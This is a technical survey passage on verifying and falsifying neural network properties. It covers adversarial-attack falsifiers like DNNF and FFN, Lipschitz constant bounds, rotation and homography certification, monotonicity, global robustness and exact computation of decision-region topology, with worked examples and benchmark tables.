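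Researchers first developed PGD and similar methods as *adversarial attacks*, which look for a small change to an input that makes a classifier assign a different label. These attacks work on large networks, but standard attack programs only look for a changed label. *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) introduces DNNF, a tool that rewrites more general properties so that these programs can search for violations of them.

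Their example is DroNet, a network that helps to fly a drone. It receives an image of 200 × 200 pixels and returns a probability of collision P and a steering angle S. The property is that if P is at most 0.1, then S lies between −5 and 5 degrees. DNNF rewrites it in four steps:

1. It negates the property and splits the result into alternatives. DroNet breaks the property if P ≤ 0.1 and S > 5, or if P ≤ 0.1 and S < −5. Each alternative becomes a separate problem.
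2. It writes each alternative as a list of linear inequalities that use ≤. For S < −5, it replaces −5 with the next lower number that the computer can represent.
3. It adds a layer at the front of the network, so that every new input runs from 0 to 1. If an original input x runs from l to u, the layer computes x = l + (u − l)z from the new input z. DroNet's pixels already run from 0 to 1, but the two-neuron network would need x = 2z − 1.
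4. It adds two layers at the end. The first has one ReLU for each inequality, which outputs the amount by which the inequality fails. Ignoring the tiny adjustment in step 2, the second alternative gives ReLU(P − 0.1) and ReLU(S + 5). The final layer returns their sum as the score for label 0 and a constant 0 as the score for label 1.

The last part also receives a copy of the original inputs, in case an inequality involves them. The rewritten network is a classifier with two labels, and the new property is that label 0 must score higher than the other label for every input. If DroNet returns P = 0.05 and S = 2, the sum is 7 and label 0 scores higher. If an attack finds an image with P = 0.05 and S = −8, the sum is 0 and label 0 no longer scores higher, so the image is a counterexample to the original property. Shriver and colleagues prove that the original property holds exactly when all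 the rewritten ones hold, so a successful attack on any one of them shows that the original is false.

The method needs preconditions and postconditions that are combinations of linear inequalities. It covers all the properties in 16 of the 17 benchmarks the paper examined, and the exception concerns behaviour over time. DNNF itself also requires the inputs to form boxes, and fully supports 13 of the 17. It can join two networks, such as a compressed network and the original, into one and search for an input on which they disagree.

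The same rewriting helps verifiers. The tool in *DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) uses it, together with network simplifications, to translate problems for 13 verifiers. This increased the verifiers' support for existing benchmarks from 30 to 74 per cent. One example problem is to check that a clothing classifier never scores "pullover" below "sneaker" when it labels an image a coat. DNNV's *Property Reduction* page explains that only the last step of the rewriting changes for a verifier that deals with output values instead of labels. Such a verifier must prove that the first output is always above 0.

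To test DNNF, Shriver and colleagues ran five adversarial attacks and a random testing tool, TensorFuzz, against several verifiers, with a limit of one hour per problem. Three of the benchmarks gave these totals:

| Benchmark | Problems | Violations found by verifiers | Violations found by falsifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE (self-driving car) | 100 | 33 | 82 |
| MNIST (digits) | 20 | 17 | 20 |
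| DroNet (drone) | 10 | 0 | 10 |

On the small ACAS Xu aircraft networks, the verifiers did best, but the falsifiers found three violations that the verifiers missed. The fifth benchmark compared pairs of image classifiers, and none of the verifiers could run on it. PGD found the most violations there, but three other falsifiers each found at least one that no other method found. Across all the benchmarks and falsifiers, the median time to find a violation was 16 seconds.

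Attacks may not beat today's verifiers by the same margin, because the verifiers tested date from 2020 or earlier. They also scored zero on DroNet because they did not support its structure. The DAVE benchmark allows a better comparison because it has a smaller network with about 10,000 neurons and a larger one with about 83,000. Neurify, the verifier described in the previous section, found violations of 33 of the 50 properties on the smaller network, but ran out of memory on the larger one before finding any. The falsifiers' median time rose only from 20.2 seconds on the smaller network to 20.7 seconds on the larger one.

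DAVE also provides a clear example of a misleading failed search. The DeepFool attack found 44 violations on the smaller network and none on the larger. Another attack, the Basic Iterative Method, found 74 across both networks. At most 50 of those can belong to the smaller network, so DeepFool missed at least 24 on the larger. Shriver and colleagues suspect that DeepFool's default settings caused the misses.

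### Searching without gradients

Some falsifiers only run the network and compare outputs, so they work with any activation function and don't need access to the weights. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (Das, Mohalik and colleagues, 2021) describes one called FFN. It picks an output to raise or lower, depending on the property, and tries random inputs from the permitted box. If none is a counterexample, FFN keeps the best samples and shrinks the box to exclude the rest. To do this, it chooses one input coordinate and one good sample at random, then moves the box's limits on that coordinate to random positions between that sample and the worse ones. FFN then draws new samples from the smaller box.

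In the two-neuron example, suppose the first three samples are (−0.5, 0.1), (0.2, 0.1) and (0.6, −0.3), with outputs of 0, 0.4 and 1.2. The third is closest to violating the claim that y is at most 1.5. If FFN picks the coordinate x₁, it might raise the lower limit from −1 to 0.5, which excludes the other two samples. Counterexamples fill about 14 per cent of the original square but about 56 per cent of the smaller box, so the next few samples will probably include one. On a more complicated network, a cut may remove all the counterexamples, and the search then fails even though the property is false.

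Das and colleagues ran FFN on the 45 ACAS Xu networks with a limit of 60 seconds per problem. It found a counterexample for every problem in which the verifier nnenum had reported one. On one network, FFN falsified a property in half a second, compared with 6 seconds for Neurify and 50 for nnenum. The timing comparison favours FFN somewhat, because it includes only problems in which FFN succeeded in more than 90 of 100 runs. FFN found no counterexample to the first ACAS Xu property, which nnenum proved for all 45 networks. Without nnenum's proofs, FFN's result would not have shown that the property was true.

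Random sampling suits ACAS Xu networks because they have only five inputs. FFN draws 30 samples per input in each round. That is 150 samples for an ACAS Xu network, but it would be 900,000 for DAVE, which has 30,000 inputs. TensorFuzz found more violations than any other falsifier on ACAS Xu but none on DAVE, and Shriver and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of inputs.

### Test generators and neuron coverage

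Software testers often measure how much of a program's code their tests have run. *Neuron coverage* applies this idea to networks. In its simplest form, it is the share of neurons that at least one test input has switched on. A coverage-guided generator keeps a pool of inputs, makes random changes to them and checks each result for a violation. If a changed input switches on a new neuron, the generator adds it to the pool and builds later tests from it. Testers hope that unusual internal activity will lead to unusual outputs.

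Fuzzing needs no gradient, but someone has to write a check that recognises violations. DNNF reduces that work by rewriting every property into the same form. Shriver and colleagues therefore gave the coverage-guided fuzzer TensorFuzz a single check of whether label 0 still has the highest score.

High coverage is weak evidence that a property is true. In the two-neuron example, the input (0.5, 0) switches on both neurons, so one test achieves full coverage. The output is 1, which doesn't break the claim that y is at most 1.5. Requiring tests to cover every combination of on and off neurons is stricter, but the inputs (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5), (0, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0) cover all four combinations, and their outputs of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 don't break the claim either. The counterexamples lie elsewhere in the same cells. Unlike coverage, a violation score measures how close the tests came to breaking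 the property.

### Properties stated in human concepts

One might require an image classifier to label any red, octagonal sign "stop sign". An ordinary attack can't search for violations of this rule, because the classifier has no outputs for "red" or "octagonal". Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, propose adding them. For each concept, they train a small linear classifier on the values inside one of the network's layers, using labelled example images and leaving the network's own weights unchanged.

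Each concept then has a confidence between 0 and 1, as the stop sign label does. *Fuzzy logic* extends "and", "or" and "not" to such values. One version takes the smaller value for "and", and subtracts from 1 for "not". An image breaks the rule to the degree:

min(red, octagonal, 1 − stop sign)

If the confidences are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the result is 0.05. If an attack lowers the stop sign confidence to 0.3 and leaves the other two unchanged, the result rises to 0.7. The formula has a gradient almost everywhere, so gradient methods can be used to increase the result.

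An ordinary attack might remove the stop sign label by making the network stop recognising red, which doesn't break the rule that a red, octagonal sign is a stop sign. The new attack must keep the "red" and "octagonal" scores high while lowering the "stop sign" score. It can also find errors that leave the label unchanged. For the rule that a stop sign must be octagonal, it could find an image still labelled a stop sign even though the octagon classifier no longer responds.

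Dankworth and Schwalbe expect such counterexamples to be especially useful for retraining, but their position paper reports no experiments. They also acknowledge that the concept classifiers make mistakes. Running the extended network can confirm that its outputs break the rule, but a person would still have to look at the image to check whether the sign is red and octagonal.

### Control systems and surrogate networks

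Falsifiers for neural networks can also search for faults in systems that aren't neural networks. FLEXIFAL, a tool by Kundu and colleagues, does this for simulated control systems, such as a car's automatic transmission or an aircraft's system for avoiding the ground. It simulates the system many times from random starting states with random control signals, then trains a *surrogate*, a ReLU network that predicts the system's state at a given time. It then uses DNNF or a verifier to search the surrogate for a counterexample.

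The surrogate is only an approximation, so FLEXIFAL runs every counterexample on the original simulator. If the simulator doesn't reproduce the violation, the tool excludes that input and searches again. On one oscillator problem, it had to exclude as many as nine inputs.

The method using surrogate networks found violations in 14 of 37 problems. Thirteen of the others involved requirements over time that this method can't express. FLEXIFAL's second method uses a decision tree, which predicts the violation score through a series of yes-or-no questions about the starting state and control signal. The answers that lead to the worst predicted score define a range of inputs, and FLEXIFAL runs new simulations within that range. This method found violations in 33 of the 37. It can also produce many counterexamples in little extra time. For the aircraft, it took 513 seconds to find one and 650 seconds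 to find 50.

On the surrogates, the verifier nnenum was faster than PGD on most problems, but it ran out of time on two difficult navigation problems that PGD solved in some of its runs. The reported times for both exclude surrogate training, which took up to 4.3 hours.

### Why verifiers search for a counterexample first

More than two fifths of the regular competition problems that α,β-CROWN solved in 2025 had counterexamples. Trying to prove a false property can waste a lot of time. For the claim that y is at most 1.5, branch and bound can never lower the upper bound below 2, however many cases it creates, whereas PGD found a violation in two steps. A tool that only computes bounds cannot find a violation, which is why ERAN, one of the verifiers in the DNNF experiments, found none on any benchmark.

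A search that finds no violation can still be useful. In the two-neuron example, gradient ascent finds an input where y = 2, and linear relaxation proves that y is never above 3. Together, these results settle the claim "y is at most c" for every c that is below 2 or at least 3. Only the remaining values of c require branch and bound.

A falsifier's search cannot prove that a property is true, so it makes sense to limit the search time. Das and colleagues suggest running a fast falsifier on all the problems first, then giving those without a violation found to a complete verifier. Shriver and colleagues recommend running several falsifiers in parallel and stopping when any finds a violation, because no single falsifier was best on every benchmark.

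## Which geometric properties can be checked, and at what cost?

Local robustness concerns one ball around one input. Other geometric properties limit how fast the output can change, require the label to stay the same when the image is rotated, specify whether the output rises or falls as an input increases, or cover a whole input domain. Verifiers handle these by rewriting them as problems they can already solve. The computation required varies enormously. For one of these properties, most verifiers before 2026 could handle only a few dozen neurons, while engineers have built networks with two billion parameters that satisfy another by design.

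### The Lipschitz constant

The *Lipschitz constant* of a network f is the smallest number L such that ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′.

If the network has one output and distance is Euclidean, L is the length of the network's longest gradient. Take a network with four ReLUs:

s(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₂) = |x₁| + |x₂|

Away from the axes, exactly two neurons are on, and s equals ±x₁ ± x₂, with signs that depend on the quadrant. Each entry of the gradient is therefore 1 or −1, so the gradient's length is √2 (about 1.41), which is the Lipschitz constant of s.

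Once we know L, or any upper bound on it, proving local robustness takes one division. Suppose a classifier accepts inputs with s(x) ≥ 0.5 and rejects the rest. At (1, 1), s is 2, which leaves a *margin* of 1.5 above the threshold. Moving the input by a distance r lowers s by at most L · r, so the classifier accepts everything within:

r = margin / L = 1.5 / √2 ≈ 1.06

No larger radius is possible here, because the boundary point (0.25, 0.25) lies at exactly that distance. With more than two labels, one applies the same calculation to the gap between the top score and each other score, and takes the smallest radius.

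The simplest upper bound on L is the product of the layers' *norms*, where a layer's norm is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a change. The first layer of s turns a change (d₁, d₂) into (d₁, −d₁, d₂, −d₂), which is √2 times as long. The last layer adds four numbers, and its norm is 2 because it turns the change (1, 1, 1, 1), whose length is 2, into a change of 4. ReLUs never lengthen a change, so the bound is 2√2, or about 2.83, and the certified radius at (1, 1) falls to 0.53. The bound is twice the true constant because it allows all four neurons to rise together, although the neurons that receive x₁ and −x₁ can't both rise at once.

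The error tends to grow with depth. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, trained networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer, small enough for a grid search to estimate the true constant well:

| Layers | Product of norms | SeqLip | Steepest slope found on a grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 130.2 | 6.5 |
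| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

SeqLip, their improved method, looks for the worst combination of neuron slopes in one layer of ReLUs at a time. It gives exactly √2 for s, which has only one such layer. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the product of norms is about 36 million. At that value, even a margin of 10 would certify a radius of less than a millionth. An approximate version of SeqLip gives about 5.5 million, which is still of little use.

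Even the product can be wrong in practice, because programs often estimate a layer's norm by *power iteration*, which repeatedly applies the layer to a trial change until its length grows at a steady rate. The estimate approaches the norm from below, so stopping early can make L too small and the radius too large. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, showed that an attacker could exploit unsound certifiers of this kind. They wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof that a program meets its specification.

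### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing L exactly is NP-hard (at least as hard as any NP-complete problem), even with a single hidden layer. Consider a network that adds the outputs of n ReLUs. Its gradient at an input is the sum of the weight vectors of the neurons that are on. If no weight vector is a combination of the others, every on/off combination occurs at some input, so L is the length of the longest vector you can get by summing a subset of the weight vectors. For s, the weight vectors are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the longest sum is (1, 1) or one of its mirror images. Twenty neurons have about a million subsets. Finding the subset with the longest sum amounts to maximising a quadratic expression over a hypercube, a problem already known to be NP-hard.

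Even approximating the local Lipschitz constant is hard. Under a standard assumption about the difficulty of 3-SAT, *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network. The proof covers ℓₚ distances with p = 1 and p = ∞.

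The exact method, LipMIP, takes exponential time in the worst case. It extends the mixed-integer encoding of ReLUs to the backward pass that computes the gradient. For s, the gradient is (d₁ − d₂, d₃ − d₄), where each d is an on/off variable for one neuron. The solver searches for the largest gradient that a permitted input can produce, and if it stops early, it still returns a valid upper bound. LipLP lets the on/off variables take fractional values, which makes it faster but loosens the bound.

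LipSDP trades time for tightness in another way, using *semidefinite programming*. A semidefinite program optimises a linear expression while keeping a certain quadratic expression from ever becoming negative. LipSDP relies on the fact that the slope of a ReLU lies between 0 and 1. Suppose two inputs to s differ by d₁ in the first coordinate, and let a₁ and a₂ be the resulting changes in the neurons that receive x₁ and −x₁. Then:

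a₁² ≤ a₁d₁ and a₂² ≤ −a₂d₁

Adding these and rearranging gives:

(a₁ + a₂)² ≤ 2(a₁ − a₂)d₁ − (a₁ − a₂)² ≤ d₁²

So the two neurons together change s by at most |d₁|, and the other two by at most |d₂|. The sum |d₁| + |d₂| is at most √2 times the length of the change in the input, which proves the exact bound without examining any on/off combinations. LipSDP automates such arguments by giving each neuron's inequality a multiplier and searching for the best values. The original version also allowed multipliers that linked neurons, but researchers later found counterexamples to that version. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) avoids this problem by using a separate multiplier for each neuron.

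Jordan and Dimakis compared the methods on networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, with three hidden layers of 20 neurons and pixel changes of up to 0.1. They also tested similar networks on artificial data:

| Method | What it returns | Time, digits | Error, digits | Error, artificial data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | Lower bound | 0.3 s | −42% | −33% |
| LipMIP | Exact value | 69 s | 0% | 0% |
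| LipLP | Upper bound | 0.2 s | +39% | +362% |
| LipSDP | Upper bound | 21 s | +114% | +39% |
| Product of norms | Upper bound | under 0.001 s | +213% | +997% |

The comparison puts LipSDP at a disadvantage because LipSDP computes the Euclidean Lipschitz constant for the whole input space, while the experiment measured a different constant inside a box.

LipSDP's main weakness is that it scales poorly, because its matrix grows with every layer. Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) describe the semidefinite programs in *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* as intractable for practical networks with hundreds of ReLUs, unless a smaller network can replace the original near the input in question. They also give a test that can show when an upper bound equals the true constant. *ECLipsE* (2024) splits the large matrix problem into a series of small ones, so the computation grows only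 linearly with depth.

ECLipsE bounds L over the whole input space. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, adapt it to a ball around one input. After each layer, their method uses the bound computed so far to work out which neurons can switch on or off inside the ball. In a ball of radius 0.5 around (1, 1), for example, x₁ and x₂ are both positive, so two neurons of s are always on and two are always off. The network is therefore linear in that ball, and its slope is known exactly. For very small balls, their bounds come close to the norm of the gradient matrix at the centre. However, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) concludes that methods based on LipSDP generally remain much less scalable than multiplying norms.

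### Falsifying a slope limit

The points (1, 1) and (2, 2) are √2 apart, and s rises from 2 to 4 between them, so this pair refutes any slope limit below √2.

Finding such a pair is harder than finding an ordinary counterexample because the gradient of a ReLU network is constant within each linear cell, so its rate of change there is zero and can't guide a search. Scaman and Virmaux used grids and simulated annealing (a random search that sometimes accepts worse points) instead. A falsifier can also raise a false alarm where a ReLU bends. Jordan and Dimakis point out that 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) always equals x, so its slope is 1, but PyTorch computes a slope of 2 at zero. Comparing the outputs at two nearby inputs would reveal the error.

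A slope limit can be much harder to satisfy than a limit on the total change. In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) trained networks with one hidden layer of 100 neurons to respect a slope limit around images of clothing and traffic signs. The verifier Marabou couldn't prove that limit for any test image. For the same networks, it proved that the output stayed within a fixed distance δ of its original value for 100 per cent of clothing images and 97 per cent of traffic signs. Close to the original image, the slope limit allows almost no change in the output, while a fixed δ is easy to satisfy.

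### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz constant

Engineers can design a network so that its constant L is at most 1, rather than measuring L after training. An *orthogonal* matrix rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, so the matrix's norm is exactly 1. If every layer uses such a matrix and every other operation also has a constant of at most 1, the product of norms is 1 however deep the network is. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), explains that a certificate then requires only a single run of the network.

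It is difficult to keep the matrices orthogonal during training and still learn a useful classifier. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) updates each matrix by multiplying it by a small rotation, and corrects the accumulated numerical error at the end of each pass through the data. It also replaces the usual image filters with operations that shift parts of the image sideways, because shifting preserves length.

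Their largest network has two billion parameters. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, it classified 57.0 per cent of images correctly, and 41.2 per cent both correctly and with a certified Euclidean radius of 36/255. For a version trained for a radius of 1, the corresponding figures were 41.0 and 22.4 per cent. The earlier BRONet, with 86 million parameters, had already certified 40.7 per cent at the smaller radius using extra generated images, so the gain at that radius was only half a percentage point. These radii are also small. Changing one colour channel of one pixel from its minimum to its maximum moves the image by a Euclidean distance of 1.

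Whichever method provides L, the user still has to choose the distance measure and decide what radius is large enough.

### Rotations and other transformations

A slightly rotated photograph shows the same object, but many of its pixels may change a great deal. If R(x₀, θ) is the picture x₀ rotated by an angle θ, robustness to rotations of up to 30 degrees means:

for every θ from −30° to 30°: f gives R(x₀, θ) the same label as x₀

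Checking robustness over a norm ball can't replace checking robustness to rotation. A modest rotation can change a pixel by 0.5, so an ℓ∞ ball that contains the rotated picture may need a radius of 0.5. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a ball of that radius around any picture also contains the grey picture with every pixel at 0.5. No classifier can therefore be locally robust at that radius around two pictures with different labels.

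To rotate a digital picture, a program finds where each pixel's centre lay before the rotation and takes a weighted average of the nearest original pixels. The weights depend on the sine and cosine of the angle. Suppose the centre column of a picture is black (0) and the column to its right is white (1). Follow two pixels, one just to the right of the centre and one just above it. After an anticlockwise rotation by θ, where θ is between 0 and 90 degrees, their values are:

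(cos θ, sin θ)

The pair therefore moves along a quarter of a circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The straight line between those points passes through (0.5, 0.5), but the real picture at 45 degrees has values of about (0.71, 0.71). With hundreds of pixels, the rotated pictures still form a single curve, but in a space of hundreds of dimensions.

Most verifiers need a set with flat sides, so a certifier has to enclose the curve. For angles from 0 to 30 degrees, the simplest enclosure is a box in which the first pixel lies between 0.86 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5. The box includes (1, 0.5), which combines the first pixel at 0 degrees with the second at 30. Bounds that depend on the angle avoid most of these impossible pictures. With θ in degrees, the first pixel satisfies:

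1 − 0.0045θ ≤ cos θ ≤ 1.034 − 0.0045θ

This band is about a quarter as wide as the box in that direction. The verifier can now treat θ as the input and use linear relaxation for the rest of the network. Halving the angle range makes the band roughly four times narrower, but the verifier then has to solve two problems instead of one.

In a real picture, a pixel's value also bends wherever its source point crosses into a new group of original pixels. To find lines that are certain to enclose the value, certifiers use *Lipschitz optimisation*. They sample the value at several angles and use a limit on its rate of change to bound it between samples. If the samples are 1 degree apart and the value changes by at most 0.02 per degree, the value can't rise more than 0.01 above the higher of two neighbouring samples. If the bounds are too loose, the certifier divides the range of angles further.

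Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, combine this approach with improved linear relaxation and run it on graphics processors. Their tool, Super-DeepG, handles rotation, scaling, shearing and translation, and they report better precision and speed than earlier work. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) extends certification to the distortions that appear when a camera moves in three dimensions. It tested image classifiers from the annual verification competition and reports these percentages of cases as robust:

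| Camera movement | Digits (MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Traffic signs (GTSRB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0–5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch, 0–5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw, 0–5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Sideways (x), 0–1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |

Roll rotates the picture in its own plane, while pitch and yaw tilt it relative to the camera. The traffic sign results need some caution because 178 cases timed out and remain undecided. Computing bounds that enclose the pictures can take longer than verifying the network. For CIFAR-10, the reported times were 1,859 seconds to generate the bounds and 41 seconds to verify the network.

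A single rotation angle at which the label changes refutes the property. Because rotation has only one parameter, a falsifier can test thousands of angles with little computation, but this doesn't prove that the property holds at the angles in between. The user has to choose the angle range, the rule for averaging pixels, and how to fill the corners left empty by the rotation. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* fills them with black.

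### Monotonicity

A house-price network that never predicts a lower price for a larger floor area is *monotone* in floor area. For a chosen list M of inputs, the property is:

for every x and x′: if xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ for each i in M, and all other inputs are equal, then f(x) ≤ f(x′)

A counterexample to monotonicity is a pair of points between which the listed inputs rise or stay the same and the output falls. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) fixes one point x and searches for another with smaller values of the listed inputs but a higher output. For a ReLU network, this search is a mixed-integer program. If the highest output the solver finds is no greater than f(x), x has no such counterexample. The method handles smooth activation functions by enclosing them between piecewise linear ones.

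Proving monotonicity over the whole domain means comparing all pairs, but slopes provide a shortcut. A piecewise linear network is monotone in an input exactly when its slope with respect to that input is never negative in any cell. Return to the network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). If d₁ and d₂ record whether its neurons are on, the slopes are:

with respect to x₁: d₁ + d₂
with respect to x₂: d₁ − d₂

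The slope with respect to x₁ can only be 0, 1 or 2, so y is monotone in x₁. The slope with respect to x₂ is −1 when only the second neuron is on. A search in that cell finds a counterexample in which raising x₂ from −1 to 0, with x₁ fixed at 0, lowers y from 1 to 0.

In larger networks, a solver has to find the lowest slope that an actual input can produce, and the computation required again grows with the number of on/off combinations. A deep network can instead be split into blocks that are checked separately. If every block is monotone in all its inputs, so is the whole network. But a monotone network can contain blocks that aren't monotone, so this method can fail to prove that a network is monotone even when it is. A quicker test uses only the signs of the weights. If every weight on every path from an input to the output is non-negative, the network is monotone in that input, whatever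 its size. Engineers can impose this condition during training, though it rules out many monotone functions that the network could otherwise represent.

Monotonicity also reduces the computation needed to verify other properties. If a function rises with every input, its lowest and highest values over a box occur at two opposite corners, so two runs of the network give the exact range. A *mixed-monotone* function separates into rising and falling parts, which allows similar bounds. For s, the terms ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂) rise and the other two fall. If both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1, using the lower limits in the rising terms and the upper limits in the falling ones gives s ≥ 1, and swapping them gives s ≤ 2, both of which are exact. If the inputs run from −1 to 1, the same method gives an upper bound of 4, although the true maximum is 2. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification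 Without Set Propagation* (2026) trains networks to have the required structure.

To check monotonicity, the user has to specify which inputs it applies to, the direction of each effect and the domain. A solver can't derive from the weights that, for example, a larger floor area should never lower the predicted price of a house.

### Global robustness

Local robustness around every image in a test set leaves the inputs in between unexamined. Requiring the same label within a distance ε of every possible input isn't realistic, because any classifier that uses two labels has a decision boundary, and points on either side of it break the rule. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) limits the change in the output over a box Ω of inputs instead:

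for every x and x′ in Ω: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ δ

Another version, *confidence-based global robustness*, requires the same label only when the network is sufficiently confident:

for every x and x′ in Ω: confidence at x ≥ κ and ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ x and x′ have the same label

The threshold κ excludes most inputs near the boundary, where the scores are close. A counterexample to either version is a pair of inputs, but for the confidence-based version, one of the two must also reach the threshold.

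A tool can reduce this to an ordinary verification problem by placing two copies of the network side by side and requiring their inputs to lie within ε of each other. The combined network has twice as many inputs and neurons, which squares the number of possible on/off combinations of neurons. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the competition's standard file format cannot express properties that relate two inputs without special tooling.

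Bounding the two copies separately gives a loose bound on their difference. Suppose both inputs to s lie between −1 and 1, no coordinate differs by more than 0.1 between the copies, and δ is 0.5. Interval bounds place each output between 0 and 4, which only limits the difference to 4. If the tool instead tracks the difference between matching neurons, each pair contributes at most 0.1, and the total is at most 0.4. This is below δ, so it proves the property, although the true maximum is 0.2.

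*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) applies zonotopes to this kind of comparison for the confidence-based version. It reports that its method outperforms earlier verifiers for that property, which could handle at most tens of neurons, compared with thousands for local robustness. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* builds on an approximate method for the version with δ and splits the problem into cases.

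A Lipschitz bound can prove the property with much less computation. If L is valid throughout Ω, the output can change by at most L · ε between any two inputs within ε of each other, so the property holds whenever L · ε ≤ δ. LipNeXt's two-billion-parameter network has a constant of at most 1, so it has global robustness with δ = ε over its whole input space. The same constant means that the gap between two scores can shrink by at most √2 times the distance moved, so any input whose top score leads by more than √2 · ε keeps its label throughout a ball of radius ε. For an ordinary network, the best available L is often too large to prove anything useful, and the two-copy method is the remaining option. Both methods require the user to supply the domain Ω, the distance ε and either the permitted change δ or the confidence threshold κ.

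## How can the topology of a decision region be computed exactly or proved?

A finite calculation can determine whether a ReLU network's decision region is connected, even though there are infinitely many possible paths between its points. The network divides its input space into finitely many *polyhedra*, flat-sided cells on which it is linear. Within each cell, the inputs whose score reaches a given threshold also form a polyhedron, so the decision region is a finite union of polyhedra.

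The straight line segment between any two points of a polyhedron stays inside it. The region is therefore in one piece exactly when we can get from any of its polyhedra to any other by moving between polyhedra that touch.

An example is the region of the square [−1, 1]² where the function from the previous section, s(x) = |x₁| + |x₂|, is at least 0.5. The axes cut the square into four smaller squares, and s is linear on each. The threshold removes a triangle at the origin from each small square and leaves a pentagon. The top right pentagon has corners (0.5, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0.5). Each pentagon shares one edge with each of its two neighbours, so four edges are shared. Together the pentagons have 12 vertices, 16 edges (four times five, minus the four shared ones) and 4 faces.

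The *Euler characteristic* of a flat shape is the number of vertices minus edges plus faces, and it always equals b₀ − b₁:

12 − 16 + 4 = 0 = b₀ − b₁

The pentagons form a single chain around the origin, so b₀ = 1 and therefore b₁ = 1. The region is in one piece and has one hole.

With more than two inputs, the Euler characteristic mixes too many Betti numbers together, and a program has to compute each one separately. It records which vertices bound each edge, which edges bound each face, and so on, in a series of matrices ∂₁, ∂₂, … whose entries are 0 or 1. Using arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0, the Betti numbers are:

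bₖ = (number of k-dimensional cells) − rank ∂ₖ − rank ∂ₖ₊₁

In the example, ∂₁ has rank 11 and ∂₂ has rank 4, so b₁ = 16 − 11 − 4 = 1. The 16 edges contain five independent loops, and the pentagons fill in four of them, which leaves one.

### Masden's algorithm

The hard part is finding the cells and working out how they fit together. *Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions* (Masden, 2022) gives an algorithm that does this for cells of every dimension. It labels each cell with a *sign sequence*, which has one entry per neuron: 1 if the sum entering the neuron is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is zero. The last entry is the sign of the network's output, so the decision boundary consists of the cells whose last entry is 0.

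The two-neuron network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) shows how this works. Suppose a classifier accepts an input if y is at least 0.5. Its decision boundary has five parts:

| Part of the boundary | Sign of x₁ + x₂ | Sign of x₁ − x₂ | Sign of y − 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point (0.25, 0.25) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Point (0.25, −0.25) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Segment between the two points | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ray going up and left from (0.25, 0.25) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
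| Ray going down and left from (0.25, −0.25) | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The algorithm builds this list from the vertices upwards:

1. In the first layer, it finds every point where as many neurons as there are inputs have a sum of zero. Here the lines x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ − x₂ = 0 cross at the origin.
2. It moves to the next layer and treats each existing cell in turn, because the next layer's sums are linear there. It solves for the points where a new sum is zero on the cell's edges or corners, and discards solutions that lie outside the cell. Where both neurons are on, y − 0.5 equals 2x₁ − 0.5, which is zero on the cell's two edges at (0.25, 0.25) and (0.25, −0.25).
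3. It runs the network on each vertex to find the signs that are not zero.
4. It replaces the zeros of each vertex with 1 or −1 to obtain the cells that meet there. From (1, 0, 0) it gets the two boundary edges (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0).

The edge (1, 1, 0) also comes from the other vertex, so it joins the two. Each of the remaining edges has only one vertex and extends to infinity. The algorithm closes such edges by adding a single "vertex at infinity". The boundary then has three vertices and three edges that form one loop, so the original boundary has one unbounded piece and no bounded ones. To study the region instead of its boundary, a program can keep the cells whose last sign is 0 or 1.

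Masden proves that, for almost every network, the vertices and their signs determine how all the cells fit together. The exceptions include s, because the neurons that receive x₁ and −x₁ switch at the same line. A slight change to the weights separates the two lines.

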